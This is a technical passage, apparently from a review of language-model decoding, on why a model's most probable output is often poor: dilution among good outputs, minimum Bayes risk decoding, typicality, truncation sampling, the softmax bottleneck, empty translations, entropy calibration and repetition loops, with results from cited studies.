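GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly but only 13% of the least likely. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to five models and found the effect in most cases. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. When the task was to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, GPT-4's accuracy was 83% for likely results and 2% for unlikely ones. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a result from the same research in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29. The numeral 29 is as short as 30 and has no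 more synonyms, so length and wording can't explain the difference.

The explanation that McCoy and colleagues offer uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output}).$$

For a cipher, the first factor on the right should determine the answer, since only one sentence fits the coded text. But if the model decodes imperfectly, several sentences seem to fit, and the general probability of each sentence then affects the choice. Suppose the coded text fits "chanted" ten times better than "changed", but "changed" is a hundred times more likely in that sentence. The model will then give "changed" ten times the probability of "chanted". McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour should resemble the result of this calculation, not that models carry it out.

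GPT-4 did make this mistake with "chanted". In a set of sentences with one word altered in this way, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more likely sentence more often than the correct one. GPT-4 could hardly decode a rare cipher with a shift of 10, and it turned one sentence about a doctor of humanities into the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Some errors need another explanation. GPT-4 once wrote "decryption" when the answer was the more common word "decision", probably because the instructions had mentioned a cipher.

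"Low probability" here refers to a sentence's probability without the prompt. A perfect decoder would give the correct sentence a probability close to 1 once it had seen the coded text, however odd the sentence was. The drop in accuracy is therefore a defect in the models, although McCoy and colleagues claim only that unlikely outputs are harder for models to produce, not impossible. They mostly asked for answers without step-by-step reasoning.

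Reasoning reduces the effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave four of the tasks to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. On all four tasks, it tended to write more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. Earlier models had done much worse on rare versions of a task, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. o1-preview did almost as well on rare versions as on common ones, but the gap returned when the researchers made the sorting and cipher tasks harder.

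*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. On ciphers with a shift of 12, GPT-4o's best exact-match score was 36% for natural text and 20% for random text. This comparison is looser because random strings differ from English in more than their probability. Neither result establishes how large the effect is in 2026 reasoning models. McCoy and colleagues suggest letting a model run code, which would decode an odd sentence as reliably as an ordinary one. But the model might still have to copy out the result, and they cite earlier work in which models often corrected a typo in a sentence they were asked to repeat.

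## The view that maximising is the mistake, not the model

A model can spread its probability sensibly over a huge number of texts, nearly all of them good, and still have a poor text as its mode. On this view, a bad mode is not necessarily a fault in the model, and the mistake is to look for the most probable text. Aziz and Eikema (2025), in *Harnessing LM Uncertainty for Decision Making*, say that a model supplies predictions "about what is possible, not about what ought to be". The decoding method then determines which text is produced.

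### Why a random draw misses the mode

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, illustrate the point with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the likelier result of every toss. Its probability is $0.6^{100}$, or about $6.5 \times 10^{-23}$. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is far less probable:

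$$\frac{0.6^{100}}{0.6^{60} \times 0.4^{40}} = 1.5^{40} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{7}.$$

All heads is thus about 11 million times as likely as any one of these sequences. But there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ of them, and together they have a probability of 8%. Sequences with between 50 and 70 heads have a total probability of about 97%. Someone who repeated the experiment a billion times would almost certainly never see 100 heads.

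The probabilities in this example are exactly right, but anyone who looked only at the mode would conclude that the coin never lands tails. Similarly, a very short mode doesn't show that a model puts most of its probability on short texts.

Aboulalaâ distinguishes why a draw misses the mode from why nobody would want the mode anyway. The coin example explains only the first. There is nothing wrong with 100 heads as a sequence, so the example can't explain why a mode would be bad.

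### How a rare bad output becomes the mode

One explanation is that good outputs have to share probability with each other. Suppose a translation model gives the empty output a probability of 1 in 1,000 and shares the rest equally among 50,000 good translations. Each good translation then has a probability of about 1 in 50,000, which makes the empty output the most probable one by a factor of 50. Choosing the most probable output would therefore return the empty one, even though plain sampling would return a good translation 999 times in 1,000.

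Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, work out when this happens. (MAP, short for "maximum a posteriori", is the field's name for choosing the most probable output.) Suppose that $g$ good outputs are equally likely, and that $b$ bad ones, also equally likely, have a total probability of $\epsilon$. The mode is good as long as

$$\frac{\epsilon}{b} < \frac{1-\epsilon}{g}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \epsilon < \frac{b}{b+g}.$$

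If a short sentence has 20 good translations and there are 10 bad outputs, the bad outputs can have up to a third of the total probability before one of them becomes the mode. A scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ possible good abstracts. With the same 10 bad outputs, the limit would be $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion were bad, a perfectly trained model would have a bad mode, because the distribution it learned from would have one too.

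Yoshida and colleagues applied Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search to a Chinese-to-English translation system. The most probable output was empty for 57.7% of sentences, and more often for long sentences than for short ones. But the probability of the empty output fell as sentences got longer, more slowly than the number of possible translations grew. This is good evidence for dilution, because a model that had simply learned to stop too early on long sentences would give the empty output a higher probability on those sentences.

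They also searched for the modes of LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, on 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of the instructions, compared with 16% and 7.7% for two versions trained to follow instructions. When LLaMA's mode was not empty, the instruction usually asked for a fact with a single answer, so the probability was split among few good outputs. A separate question is why training leaves any noticeable probability on empty outputs.

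### What samples from translation models look like

If a learned distribution is sound, its samples should resemble human translations as a group, whatever its mode looks like. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) tested this on systems that translate English to and from German, Nepali or Sinhala. For each language pair, they held back 6,000 sentence pairs from the training data and compared human translations, plain samples and beam search outputs for these sentences.

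The samples were fairly close in length to the human translations, while beam search outputs were usually shorter. Eikema and Aziz also measured how well each set matched the training data in words, pairs of adjacent words and word order. The human translations usually matched best, followed by the samples and then the beam search outputs. Judging the model only by its beam search outputs would therefore suggest a bias toward short translations that its samples mostly lack.

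They then drew 1,000 plain samples per sentence to see how widely the model spread its probability. The ranges below cover the language directions.

| | Held-back training sentences | Test set, German | Test sets, Nepali and Sinhala |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of probability covered by the samples | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Sentences whose beam search output was among the samples | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |

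For many test sentences, all 1,000 samples were different. An empty output appeared at least once for between 2.8% and 33.3% of test sentences, depending on the translation direction. Where it appeared, it appeared 1.2 times on average. Eikema and Aziz did not run an exact search, so they did not measure the mode's share of the probability directly. If the mode was often empty, as they thought likely, its share was about one in a thousand or less. They call the choice of such a mode "essentially arbitrary".

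The comparison with the training data is a fairly weak test of the model, because translations can have the right length and mix of words and still get the meaning wrong. But the results show that beam search introduced some faults that critics had blamed on the model.

### Choosing by expected utility

Rejecting the mode leaves open which output to choose. Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, an older method from speech recognition and statistical translation. It needs a utility function $u(y, h)$, which measures how good it would be to output $h$ if $y$ were the ideal output. Nobody knows the ideal output, so the method averages over the model's distribution:

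$$h^* = \arg\max_h \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, u(y, h).$$

In an invented example, a model gives four outputs for a sentence about a train. The utility is the number of words two outputs share, divided by four. An empty output has a utility of 1 if the ideal output is also empty and 0 otherwise.

| Output | Probability | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (empty) | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| The train was delayed | 0.25 | 0.54 |
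| The train came late | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| The train was late | 0.22 | 0.60 |

"The train was late" shares three words with each of the other two sentences, so its expected utility is $0.22 + 0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.25$, or about 0.60. It has the highest expected utility of the four outputs, despite being the least probable, because it resembles most of what the model might have written. The empty output is the mode, but its expected utility is lower because it resembles none of the others.

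Choosing the most probable output, the mode, is a special case of maximising expected utility. If the utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, an output's expected utility equals its probability, so the mode is the best choice. But this utility treats a good paraphrase as no better than gibberish, which is not how people judge translations. Self-consistency is another special case, with a utility of 1 for outputs that reach the same final answer and 0 for the rest.

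In practice, Eikema and Aziz drew 30 plain samples, scored each one against all 30, and returned the one with the highest average score. They used METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference translation, both as the utility and to judge the results. The table gives the scores on the test sets. The last column shows the score when the best of the 30 samples was picked using the human reference.

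| Direction | One plain sample | Beam search | MBR | Best of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to German | 20.5 | 34.9 | 31.5 | 35.7 |
| German to English | 26.6 | 39.4 | 37.3 | 41.0 |
| English to Nepali | 30.6 | 31.3 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
| Nepali to English | 12.8 | 17.2 | 16.6 | 20.1 |
| English to Sinhala | 30.3 | 30.3 | 34.8 | 36.8 |
| Sinhala to English | 13.7 | 18.4 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

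MBR did much better than a single sample but beat beam search in only two of the six translation directions. The comparison also favoured MBR, because METEOR was both the utility and the evaluation metric. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) found that choosing a utility closely related to any of the usual metrics can raise the score on that metric. In the paper's own tests, MBR did not generally beat beam search.

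The better evidence for the view is that MBR translations improve with more computation, whereas wider beams eventually make translations worse. In *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Eikema and Aziz (2021) found that quality kept rising as they increased the number of samples from 30 to 405. Using 405 samples requires 164,025 comparisons per sentence. Their English–German test took 23,156 seconds, plus the time to generate the samples, compared with 194 seconds for beam search. First discarding weak candidates with a faster utility cut the 23,156 seconds to 726.

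Müller and Sennrich also compared beam search and MBR on models trained on corrupted data, in which some "translations" were just copies of the source sentence. When about 10% of the examples were copies, beam search returned a copy for about half of the test sentences, and MBR for less than 10%. Both methods used the same model, so the extra copies came from beam search. Müller and Sennrich admit the setting is artificial, since developers can easily remove copies from real data. With BLEU as the utility, MBR also produced translations that were too short, and it still used common words too often.

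*Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) points out that the MBR formula requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows, so researchers have to use the model's probabilities instead. MBR can reject an odd but probable output, but it can't help if most of the samples are wrong in the same way.

### Whether good text carries a typical amount of information

The information content of a text is $I(y) = -\log P(y)$, so a less probable text carries more information. The average information content of a model's plain samples is the model's entropy, $H$. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation*, propose that text seems human when its information content is close to the entropy:

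$$H - \varepsilon \le I(y) \le H + \varepsilon.$$

Their reason is that people write to communicate efficiently. Text is dull if it carries too little information and hard to follow if it carries too much. The mode, the most probable text, carries the least information of any text, so it would be bad in itself. This explanation also fits the loops that greedy decoding produces, since the tenth repetition of a phrase adds no new information.

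*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* tested the idea on stories written by GPT-2 and news summaries written by BART, another model of that period, using seven decoding methods. Five people rated 200 texts per method for each task. The information content of the human-written and best-rated texts clustered around the model's entropy, while the worst-rated texts tended to carry much less information. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had higher average ratings than those outside it. However, according to an appendix, fewer than 5% of the rated texts carried more information than this range. The study therefore supports the claim that very probable text is bad but hardly tests the claim about very improbable text.

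*Locally Typical Sampling* turns the idea into a decoding method. At each step, the method computes the entropy of the next-token distribution and ranks the tokens by how close their information content is to that entropy. Starting with the closest, it keeps tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, then samples from those. In the rain example, the first token is "Probably", "Yes" or "No" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.03. The information contents are 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61, so "Yes" is the closest. With a threshold of 0.3, the method would keep only "Yes" and drop "Probably", the most probable token, which top-p sampling always keeps.

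Meister and colleagues had people rate stories from GPT-2 Large, trained further on story prompts. Locally typical sampling scored 4.13 or 4.15 depending on the threshold, plain sampling scored 4.13 and human stories scored 4.12, with standard errors of 0.02. These ratings are too close to show that the method improves quality, though it produced less repetition than most of the other truncation methods.

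The theory also has limits. The mathematical result behind the coin example, that nearly all the probability lies on typical sequences, assumes a process that goes on indefinitely with stable statistics. Language models don't meet these conditions, partly because texts end. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) offers a version for language models, in which strings more probable than typical ones make up a fraction of all grammatical strings that shrinks towards zero as length grows. But a typical amount of information doesn't guarantee quality, since a false sentence can have exactly the same probability as a true one.

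### Good outputs beneath bad modes

If high probability made text bad in itself, then removing the empty output from the competition should only reveal another bad text. If dilution is the problem, a good text should come next. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for a conditional mode:

$$\arg\max_y P(y \mid x, A(y) = a),$$

where $A(y)$ is some property of the output, such as its length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the overall mode was empty, with a probability of about 1 in 2,700. Among outputs of exactly 12 tokens, the most probable was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." Its probability was about 1 in 15,000. The most probable output of eight tokens was "In Thailand, four people died."

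When the required length allowed a full sentence, the conditional modes were nearly always fluent and relevant. A GPT-2 model trained on short stories gave similar results. This fits Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that exact search did well at a fixed length. However, the search was too slow for outputs longer than 12 tokens, and outputs that short have little room for loops.

Length was not the only problem with LLaMA-7B, whose modes sometimes repeated the prompt. For this model Yoshida and colleagues used an approximate search. They trained a classifier to estimate from a partial text whether the finished output would be acceptable, and ran beam search with the score

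$$\log P(y_{1:t} \mid x) + \log P(\text{acceptable} \mid y_{1:t}, x).$$

People preferred these outputs in 55.0% of comparisons and those of ordinary beam search in 30.5%. But the classifier learned what counted as acceptable from a reward model's quality scores, so the search steered towards good answers in general. Its success doesn't show that removing degenerate outputs would have been enough. Yoshida and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

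The translation results are evidence against a strict form of the information account. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that the mode is atypical unless a distribution has very low entropy, but reports that atypical outputs are sometimes helpful. Dilution explains the translation results better because it attributes the problem to particular bad outputs rather than to high probability itself.

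### If the distribution is sound, why are plain samples poor?

Plain samples from a perfect model of human text would be as good as human text, but GPT-2's samples were worse. In the translation experiments, a single sample scored up to 14.4 points below beam search. These results are the most serious objection to the view that only maximising is at fault.

Eikema and Aziz reply that plain sampling is for inspecting a distribution, not choosing an output. A translation drawn at random from the work of competent translators would sometimes be clumsy, and choosing carefully among several would give better results. This reply works fairly well for translation, where the best of 30 samples beat beam search in every translation direction. But it doesn't explain why GPT-2's samples were worse than human passages, because each human passage is also a single draw.

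Another reply is that sampling and maximising are vulnerable to different kinds of noise. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. A perfect model's samples would contain ten misspellings on average, and fewer than 3 in 100,000 would contain none. (The paper gives $10^{-100}$, but that is the chance that every word is misspelled.) The mode would have no errors, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not. Mild sharpening would therefore improve on plain samples even from a perfect model. But this argument applies only to noise in the training text, and human writers seldom invent words like GPT-2's "umidauda".

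Meister and colleagues concede that the models themselves are part of the problem. Plain sampling already draws texts with a typical amount of information under the model, so if the model were right, there would be no need to steer it towards typical text. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, call this a paradox. They resolve it by distinguishing what is typical of the model from what is typical of the language. If $\varepsilon$ is the average error per token, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, $T$ the length and $M$ the size of the vocabulary, then the gap between the model's log loss on real text and the entropy of its own samples is at most

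$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\,\bigl(T\log M + \log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

For 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and an error of only 0.001 per token, this limit is about 15,300. The largest possible entropy of any distribution over such texts is about 10,800, so the limit rules nothing out. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee good long samples, though a worst-case limit doesn't show that real models drift this far.

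*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that GPT-2's next-token distributions became more spread out as it generated more text, whereas the spread would have stayed constant in a calibrated model. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this miscalibration in models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found little improvement with size. They suggest that this is why people truncate the distributions of large models about as much as those of small ones.

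The distribution is therefore not sound over long texts, and the claim that maximising is the only mistake is too strong. Some reasoning models looped far more often than others under the same greedy decoding, which also suggests that the model is partly at fault. The view is most convincing for translation, where outputs are short and the source sentence limits what a sample can contain.

Eikema, one of the
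 view's original proponents, has since become more cautious. In *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, Eikema (2024) argues that no existing explanation of bad modes is complete, and points out how hard it is for a model to assign sensible probabilities in contexts it has never seen. Eikema does not rule out good modes but sees no reason to expect them.

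## The view that training distorts the distribution

GPT-2's plain samples were worse than human text, so its probabilities must have been wrong somewhere. Several researchers argue that such errors are systematic, because they follow from how developers build and train models. On this view, bad modes and incoherent samples come from different faults in the model's distribution.

The most direct check compares a model with its own training text. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) did this for Pythia, a family of models with a public training corpus. For each context in a sample, Izzo counted how often each token came next in the corpus. A model that could represent any distribution would minimise its training loss by matching these frequencies. For 20% of contexts, the match was almost perfect, and moving at most 0.56% of the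 probability would have made the two distributions identical. Larger models generally matched better, but for many contexts the model's distribution still differed widely from the corpus frequencies.

Some of this mismatch is harmless. If a context occurs only once in the corpus, the counts put all the probability on the token that followed it, and a good model shouldn't copy that. But Izzo also compared models trained on the same corpus from different random starting points. For the two larger sizes tested, the runs differed less from each other than from the counts, so much of their mismatch can't be random noise from training.

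### Too much probability on bad tokens

If a model gives a token a probability of zero and the token then appears, the log loss is infinite. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, argue that a model therefore has to either know exactly which tokens are impossible or hedge by leaving a little probability on everything. Developers often go through the training text only once, so nearly every training step uses text that is new to the model, and hedging pays. They describe the result as a mixture:

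$$P(v) = \lambda P^*(v) + (1-\lambda)\,U(v).$$

Here $P^*$ is the true next-token distribution, $U$ is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and $\lambda$ is close to 1 but varies with the context. Truncation is then an attempt to remove $U$. If $\lambda$ is at least 0.8, $U$ is exactly uniform, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, then a token that never occurs in the context gets a probability of at most 4 in a million, so any token with a higher probability must be one that can occur there.

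Even a little probability on tokens that don't fit can spoil most long samples. Suppose these tokens get 1% of the probability at each step. The chance that a 200-token sample contains none of them is $0.99^{200}$, or 13%. Reducing the 1% to 0.1% would raise this chance to 82% but lower the log loss by only 0.009 per token, so training does little to fix the problem.

One bad token can also ruin what follows. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate this by mixing a uniform distribution into that of a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four using counts. Once the model drew a word that had never followed the previous four, it had no counts for the next context, and the text turned into nonsense. This is an extreme case, because neural models handle unfamiliar contexts much better.

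The smoothing account implies that top-p sampling removes good tokens. After "Donald", GPT-2 Large gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p with a threshold of 0.95 allowed nothing else. Hewitt and colleagues proposed keeping every token whose probability exceeds

$$\eta = \min(\epsilon,\; \alpha e^{-h}),$$

where $h$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution and $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The cutoff falls when many continuations are plausible. In about 300 comparisons of how well the end of a long document fitted its beginning, people preferred this method 53% of the time and top-p 40%. The rule assumes that smoothing is weaker in high-entropy contexts, which Hewitt and colleagues call their most tenuous assumption. Izzo's results fit it poorly, since the Pythia models had trouble matching the counts in frequent contexts with many continuations.

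The two larger GPT-2 models show less of this fault than the two smaller ones. On MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles human text, plain samples scored 0.59 for the smallest model, 0.37 for the next, and 0.85 and 0.88 for the two largest. Top-p samples scored between 0.87 and 0.94 at every size.

Leaked probability explains bad samples but has little to do with bad modes, since a search for the most probable text avoids the tail. The exception is the end marker, because a small error in its probability can make a very short text the mode.

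### A limit in the output layer

A model summarises the context as a list of $d$ numbers, and its output layer computes each token's score as a weighted sum of them. In GPT-2, $d$ is around a thousand and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the scores cannot all vary independently. A table of the model's log-probabilities, with a row for each token and a column for each context, has rank at most $d+1$, so every column is a combination of the same $d+1$ columns. If the same table for real language has a higher rank, some of the model's probabilities will be wrong however long it trains. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

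*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with $d = 1$ and three tokens, whose weights are 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. In one context, the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. At the minimum of the log loss, the model's distribution and the true one must have the same average weight, here about 0.585. A true distribution of 0, 0.70 and 0.30 also has almost exactly this average, so the model may have done as well as it can and still give a probability of 0.33 to a token that never occurs. Truncation can't fix this, since any threshold that removes the first token also removes the third, which is a good one.

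They also prove that truncation works in general if the model never underestimates a token's probability by too much. If every token gets at least 90% of its true probability, these amounts add up to at least 0.9, which leaves at most 0.1 for overestimates. Any token to which the model gives a probability above 0.1 must then be possible. More generally, if the model's log-probabilities are at most $\delta$ too low, a threshold of $1 - e^{-\delta}$ removes every impossible token, along with some possible ones.

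To target the bottleneck directly, Finlayson and colleagues rejected a token if a distribution that gave it zero probability could have led to the same model output. With tight truncation, this raised MAUVE scores by about 2 to 3 points out of 100 for all four sizes of GPT-2. Human raters preferred the new method only slightly, by 48% to 47% in one comparison and 43% to 38% in another. With looser truncation, no method was consistently best.

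Izzo's results suggest that the bottleneck is not the main source of error. Izzo fitted an output layer with $d = 2{,}560$, the size used in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, directly to the counts for about 84,000 contexts. The fitted layer came much closer to the counts than even the largest Pythia models did, so the limit on rank did not prevent a much better fit. But training involves about 300 billion predictions, and a fit to 84,000 contexts may not extend to all of them.

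According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), the bottleneck doesn't affect greedy decoding in theory, because any token can still rank first. It can therefore contribute to bad samples but doesn't explain greedy loops. Larger models have a larger $d$, though it remains below the vocabulary size, as noted by Finlayson and colleagues, who suspect that truncation hides the remaining errors. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still counts the bottleneck as a partial limit in practice. It also cites work by Godey and Artzi on a second problem, in which the output layer discards part of the training signal passing back into the network.

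### Why short and empty translations get too much probability

Dilution explains how an empty translation with a tiny probability can become the mode, but not why a model gives it any noticeable probability when its training data contain no empty translations. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) found two causes.

One is label smoothing, a common technique for preventing overconfidence. Instead of training the model to give the correct token a probability of 1, developers set a target of $1-\epsilon$ and divide $\epsilon$ among all the other tokens. Shi and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.1$. In their German–English system, this lowered the average log-probability of a correct token from −0.40 to −0.51, which adds up over a sentence:

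| | Correct 20-word translation | Empty translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without label smoothing | −8.0 | −8.94 |
| With label smoothing | −10.2 | −9.41 |

The empty translation is more probable than the longer one only with label smoothing, which also lowers the empty translation's log-probability. The longer translation's log-probability falls more because label smoothing lowers it at every token.

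The other cause is that every sentence ends with the same marker. The network has to make this marker likely near the right length and unlikely elsewhere, but does so imperfectly. With label smoothing, the German–English system gave the marker a probability of about 1 in 12,000 at the start of a translation, roughly 4,000 times that of the least likely token. Shi and colleagues then used a different end marker for each sentence length. The table shows how often a beam search of width 512 returned an empty translation, for 200 sentences in each direction.

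| Direction | No label smoothing | Label smoothing | Label smoothing and separate end markers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German to English | 43.0% | 52.5% | 2.5% |
| English to German | 42.5% | 52.5% | 2.0% |
| Japanese to Chinese | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Chinese to Japanese | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The shared marker matters more than label smoothing. Shi and colleagues also exempted the new markers from label smoothing, so the last column reflects two changes, but removing label smoothing altogether had a much smaller effect. The English and German outputs were still too short, at 74% and 86% of the length of the human translations.

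The differences between languages probably come from how predictable a translation's length is. When Shi and colleagues removed English–German training pairs with unusual lengths, the rate of empty translations dropped from 42.5% to 20% and, with stricter filtering, to 1%. When length is hard to predict, the model seems to give some probability even to an empty translation.

*Making the Most of your Model* argues that giving the empty output some probability is a reasonable guess about messy data, even if it is an error relative to the filtered data. Someone who knew that the data had been filtered for empty translations would still not bet $1,000 against $1 that none remained in the test set. The paper also points out that if empty outputs were removed, the mode could still be a one-word translation.

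These faults account for bad modes but hardly affect samples, since an output with a probability of 1 in 12,000 almost never appears. Size alone hasn't removed the problem. LLaMA-7B is far larger than these translation systems, but its most probable output was still empty for most instructions.

### Errors that build up over a text

During training, a model always continues human text. When it generates, it continues its own, and any odd token it has drawn becomes part of the context for the next prediction. The entropy calibration study by Cao and colleagues measures the consequences. A model is entropy calibrated if

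$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[-\log P(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P^*}[-\log P(y)].$$

The left side is the model's entropy and the right side is its log loss on human text. If the entropy is too high, samples tend to be incoherent, and if it is too low, they tend to be repetitive. A correct model satisfies the equation, so a model that violates it is wrong. Satisfying it proves little, though, because a useless model that gives every token the same probability also does so. Under that model, all texts of a given length have the same information content.

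Cao and colleagues tested base models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. Each model read the first 128 tokens of a human text and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens, with 5,000 texts per dataset. On human text, the log loss per token stayed level or fell slightly with position. In the models' own text, the entropy per token rose well above the log loss, and the gap widened as the text went on.

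To predict how scale affects this gap, they imagine a model that derails whenever it generates a token it saw only once in training. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the $i$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. After $m$ training tokens, the probability of drawing a token seen only once is then proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

If $\alpha$ is close to 1, this barely falls as $m$ grows, because more data keep bringing in new rare words. If each token has a chance $q of derailing the sample, then while $qt$ is small, a fraction of about $qt$ of the samples have derailed by position $t$. The average entropy therefore rises steadily with length.

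The table compares the predicted exponents with those that Cao and colleagues measured by plotting calibration error against model size. An exponent of zero means that calibration error does not fall as models get larger.

| | Wikipedia | Stories | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power-law exponent $\alpha$ | 0.918 | 1.114 | 1.5 |
| Predicted scaling exponent | 0.089 | −0.10 | −0.33 |
| Measured, Pythia and Llama 2 | about 0 | about 0 | about −0.2 |
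| Measured, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |

In the newer families, a model ten times as large has about 26% less calibration error on prose and 55% less on code. At an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times the scale. The agreement with the theory is encouraging, but it rests on only three datasets. The formula also assumes an infinite vocabulary, for which values of $\alpha$ below 1 are impossible. Most of the developers have not published their training data, so nobody can tell how much of the newer families' improvement comes from better data.

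Lower temperatures and instruction training may help explain why chatbots write long, coherent answers even if large base models drift like this. Cao and colleagues found that both reduce entropy but raise the log loss on human text, which means that the model covers less of what people write. The temperature that balanced the two effects was similar for small and large models, but instruction training left the largest models with too little entropy. Llama 3 was an exception, as instruction training seemed to increase its calibration error, though they suspect a technical fault in their setup.

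#### Calibration without a higher log loss

This trade-off is not inevitable. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* had already shown that a power distribution avoids it. Let $P_\alpha(y)$ be proportional to $P(y)^{1+\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is now an adjustable setting, and let $L(\alpha)$ be the log loss of $P_\alpha$ on human text. Then

$$\frac{dL}{d\alpha} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P^*}[-\log P(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\alpha}[-\log P(y)].$$

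At the value of $\alpha$ with the lowest loss, the derivative is zero, so human texts and samples from $P_\alpha$ have the same average log probability under $P$. The same holds under $P_\alpha$, because $\log P_\alpha$ is $\log P$ rescaled and shifted, so the new model is calibrated. Its log loss is no higher than the original's, because $\alpha = 0$ was one of the options. But computing $P_\alpha$ exactly requires summing over every possible text.

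Cao and colleagues replace this sum with a correction at each token. Let $F(v)$ be the entropy of the rest of the text if token $v$ comes next. The adjusted probability of $v$ is proportional to

$$\exp\{(1+\alpha_t)\log P(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \alpha_t F(v)\}.$$

With a positive $\alpha_t$, tokens that lead to uncertain continuations become less likely. If two equally probable tokens have future entropies of 2 and 4 and $\alpha_t$ is 0.5, their adjusted probabilities are 73% and 27%. Ordinary temperature would leave them equal, because it doesn't depend on what comes later.

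The procedure works backwards. It first chooses the $\alpha_t$ that minimises the log loss at the last position. It then trains predictors of the entropy at that position, uses them to choose $\alpha_t$ one position earlier, and continues to the start. Suppose that each predictor has an average error of at most $\delta$ and that each choice of $\alpha_t$ leaves a slope of at most $\varepsilon$ in the loss. For texts of $T$ tokens, Cao and colleagues prove that the total calibration error is then at most

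$$2T\delta + \sum_{t=1}^{T}(1+\alpha_t)\varepsilon,$$

and that the log loss is no higher than before.

The proof assumes that accurate predictors of future entropy can be trained, which remains untested. The method also needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, so 1,000 positions and 50,000 tokens would require 50 million predictors. Cao and colleagues call the method impractical. The theorem shows that samples can become stable without losing variety, given accurate enough predictions of the future entropy after each token.

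Drift of this kind makes plain samples worse. It doesn't explain empty modes or greedy loops, where the text carries too little information.

### Why repetition feeds itself

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repetition changes a model's probabilities. They trained a model about the size of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia articles, gave it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability of each token. At the first repetition, over 90% of the tokens were more probable than in the original sentence. Their probabilities kept rising with further repetitions, then levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words, but the effect was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with.

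Greedy decoding is especially prone to repetition loops because it produces probable sentences and then always takes the top token, so nothing breaks the loop. Sampling produces less probable sentences to begin with and has a chance of leaving the loop at every token.

This behavior could be justified in a well-trained model. Suppose that one text in a thousand repeats a sentence forever, and that ordinary texts repeat it with a probability of 0.5 each time. After ten repetitions, the text is about equally likely to be either kind, and after twenty it is almost certainly endless. Pipis and colleagues found a similar effect in a simplified task. When looping examples made up 0.1% of the training data, the probability of continuing a loop approached 1 as the loop went on. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant.

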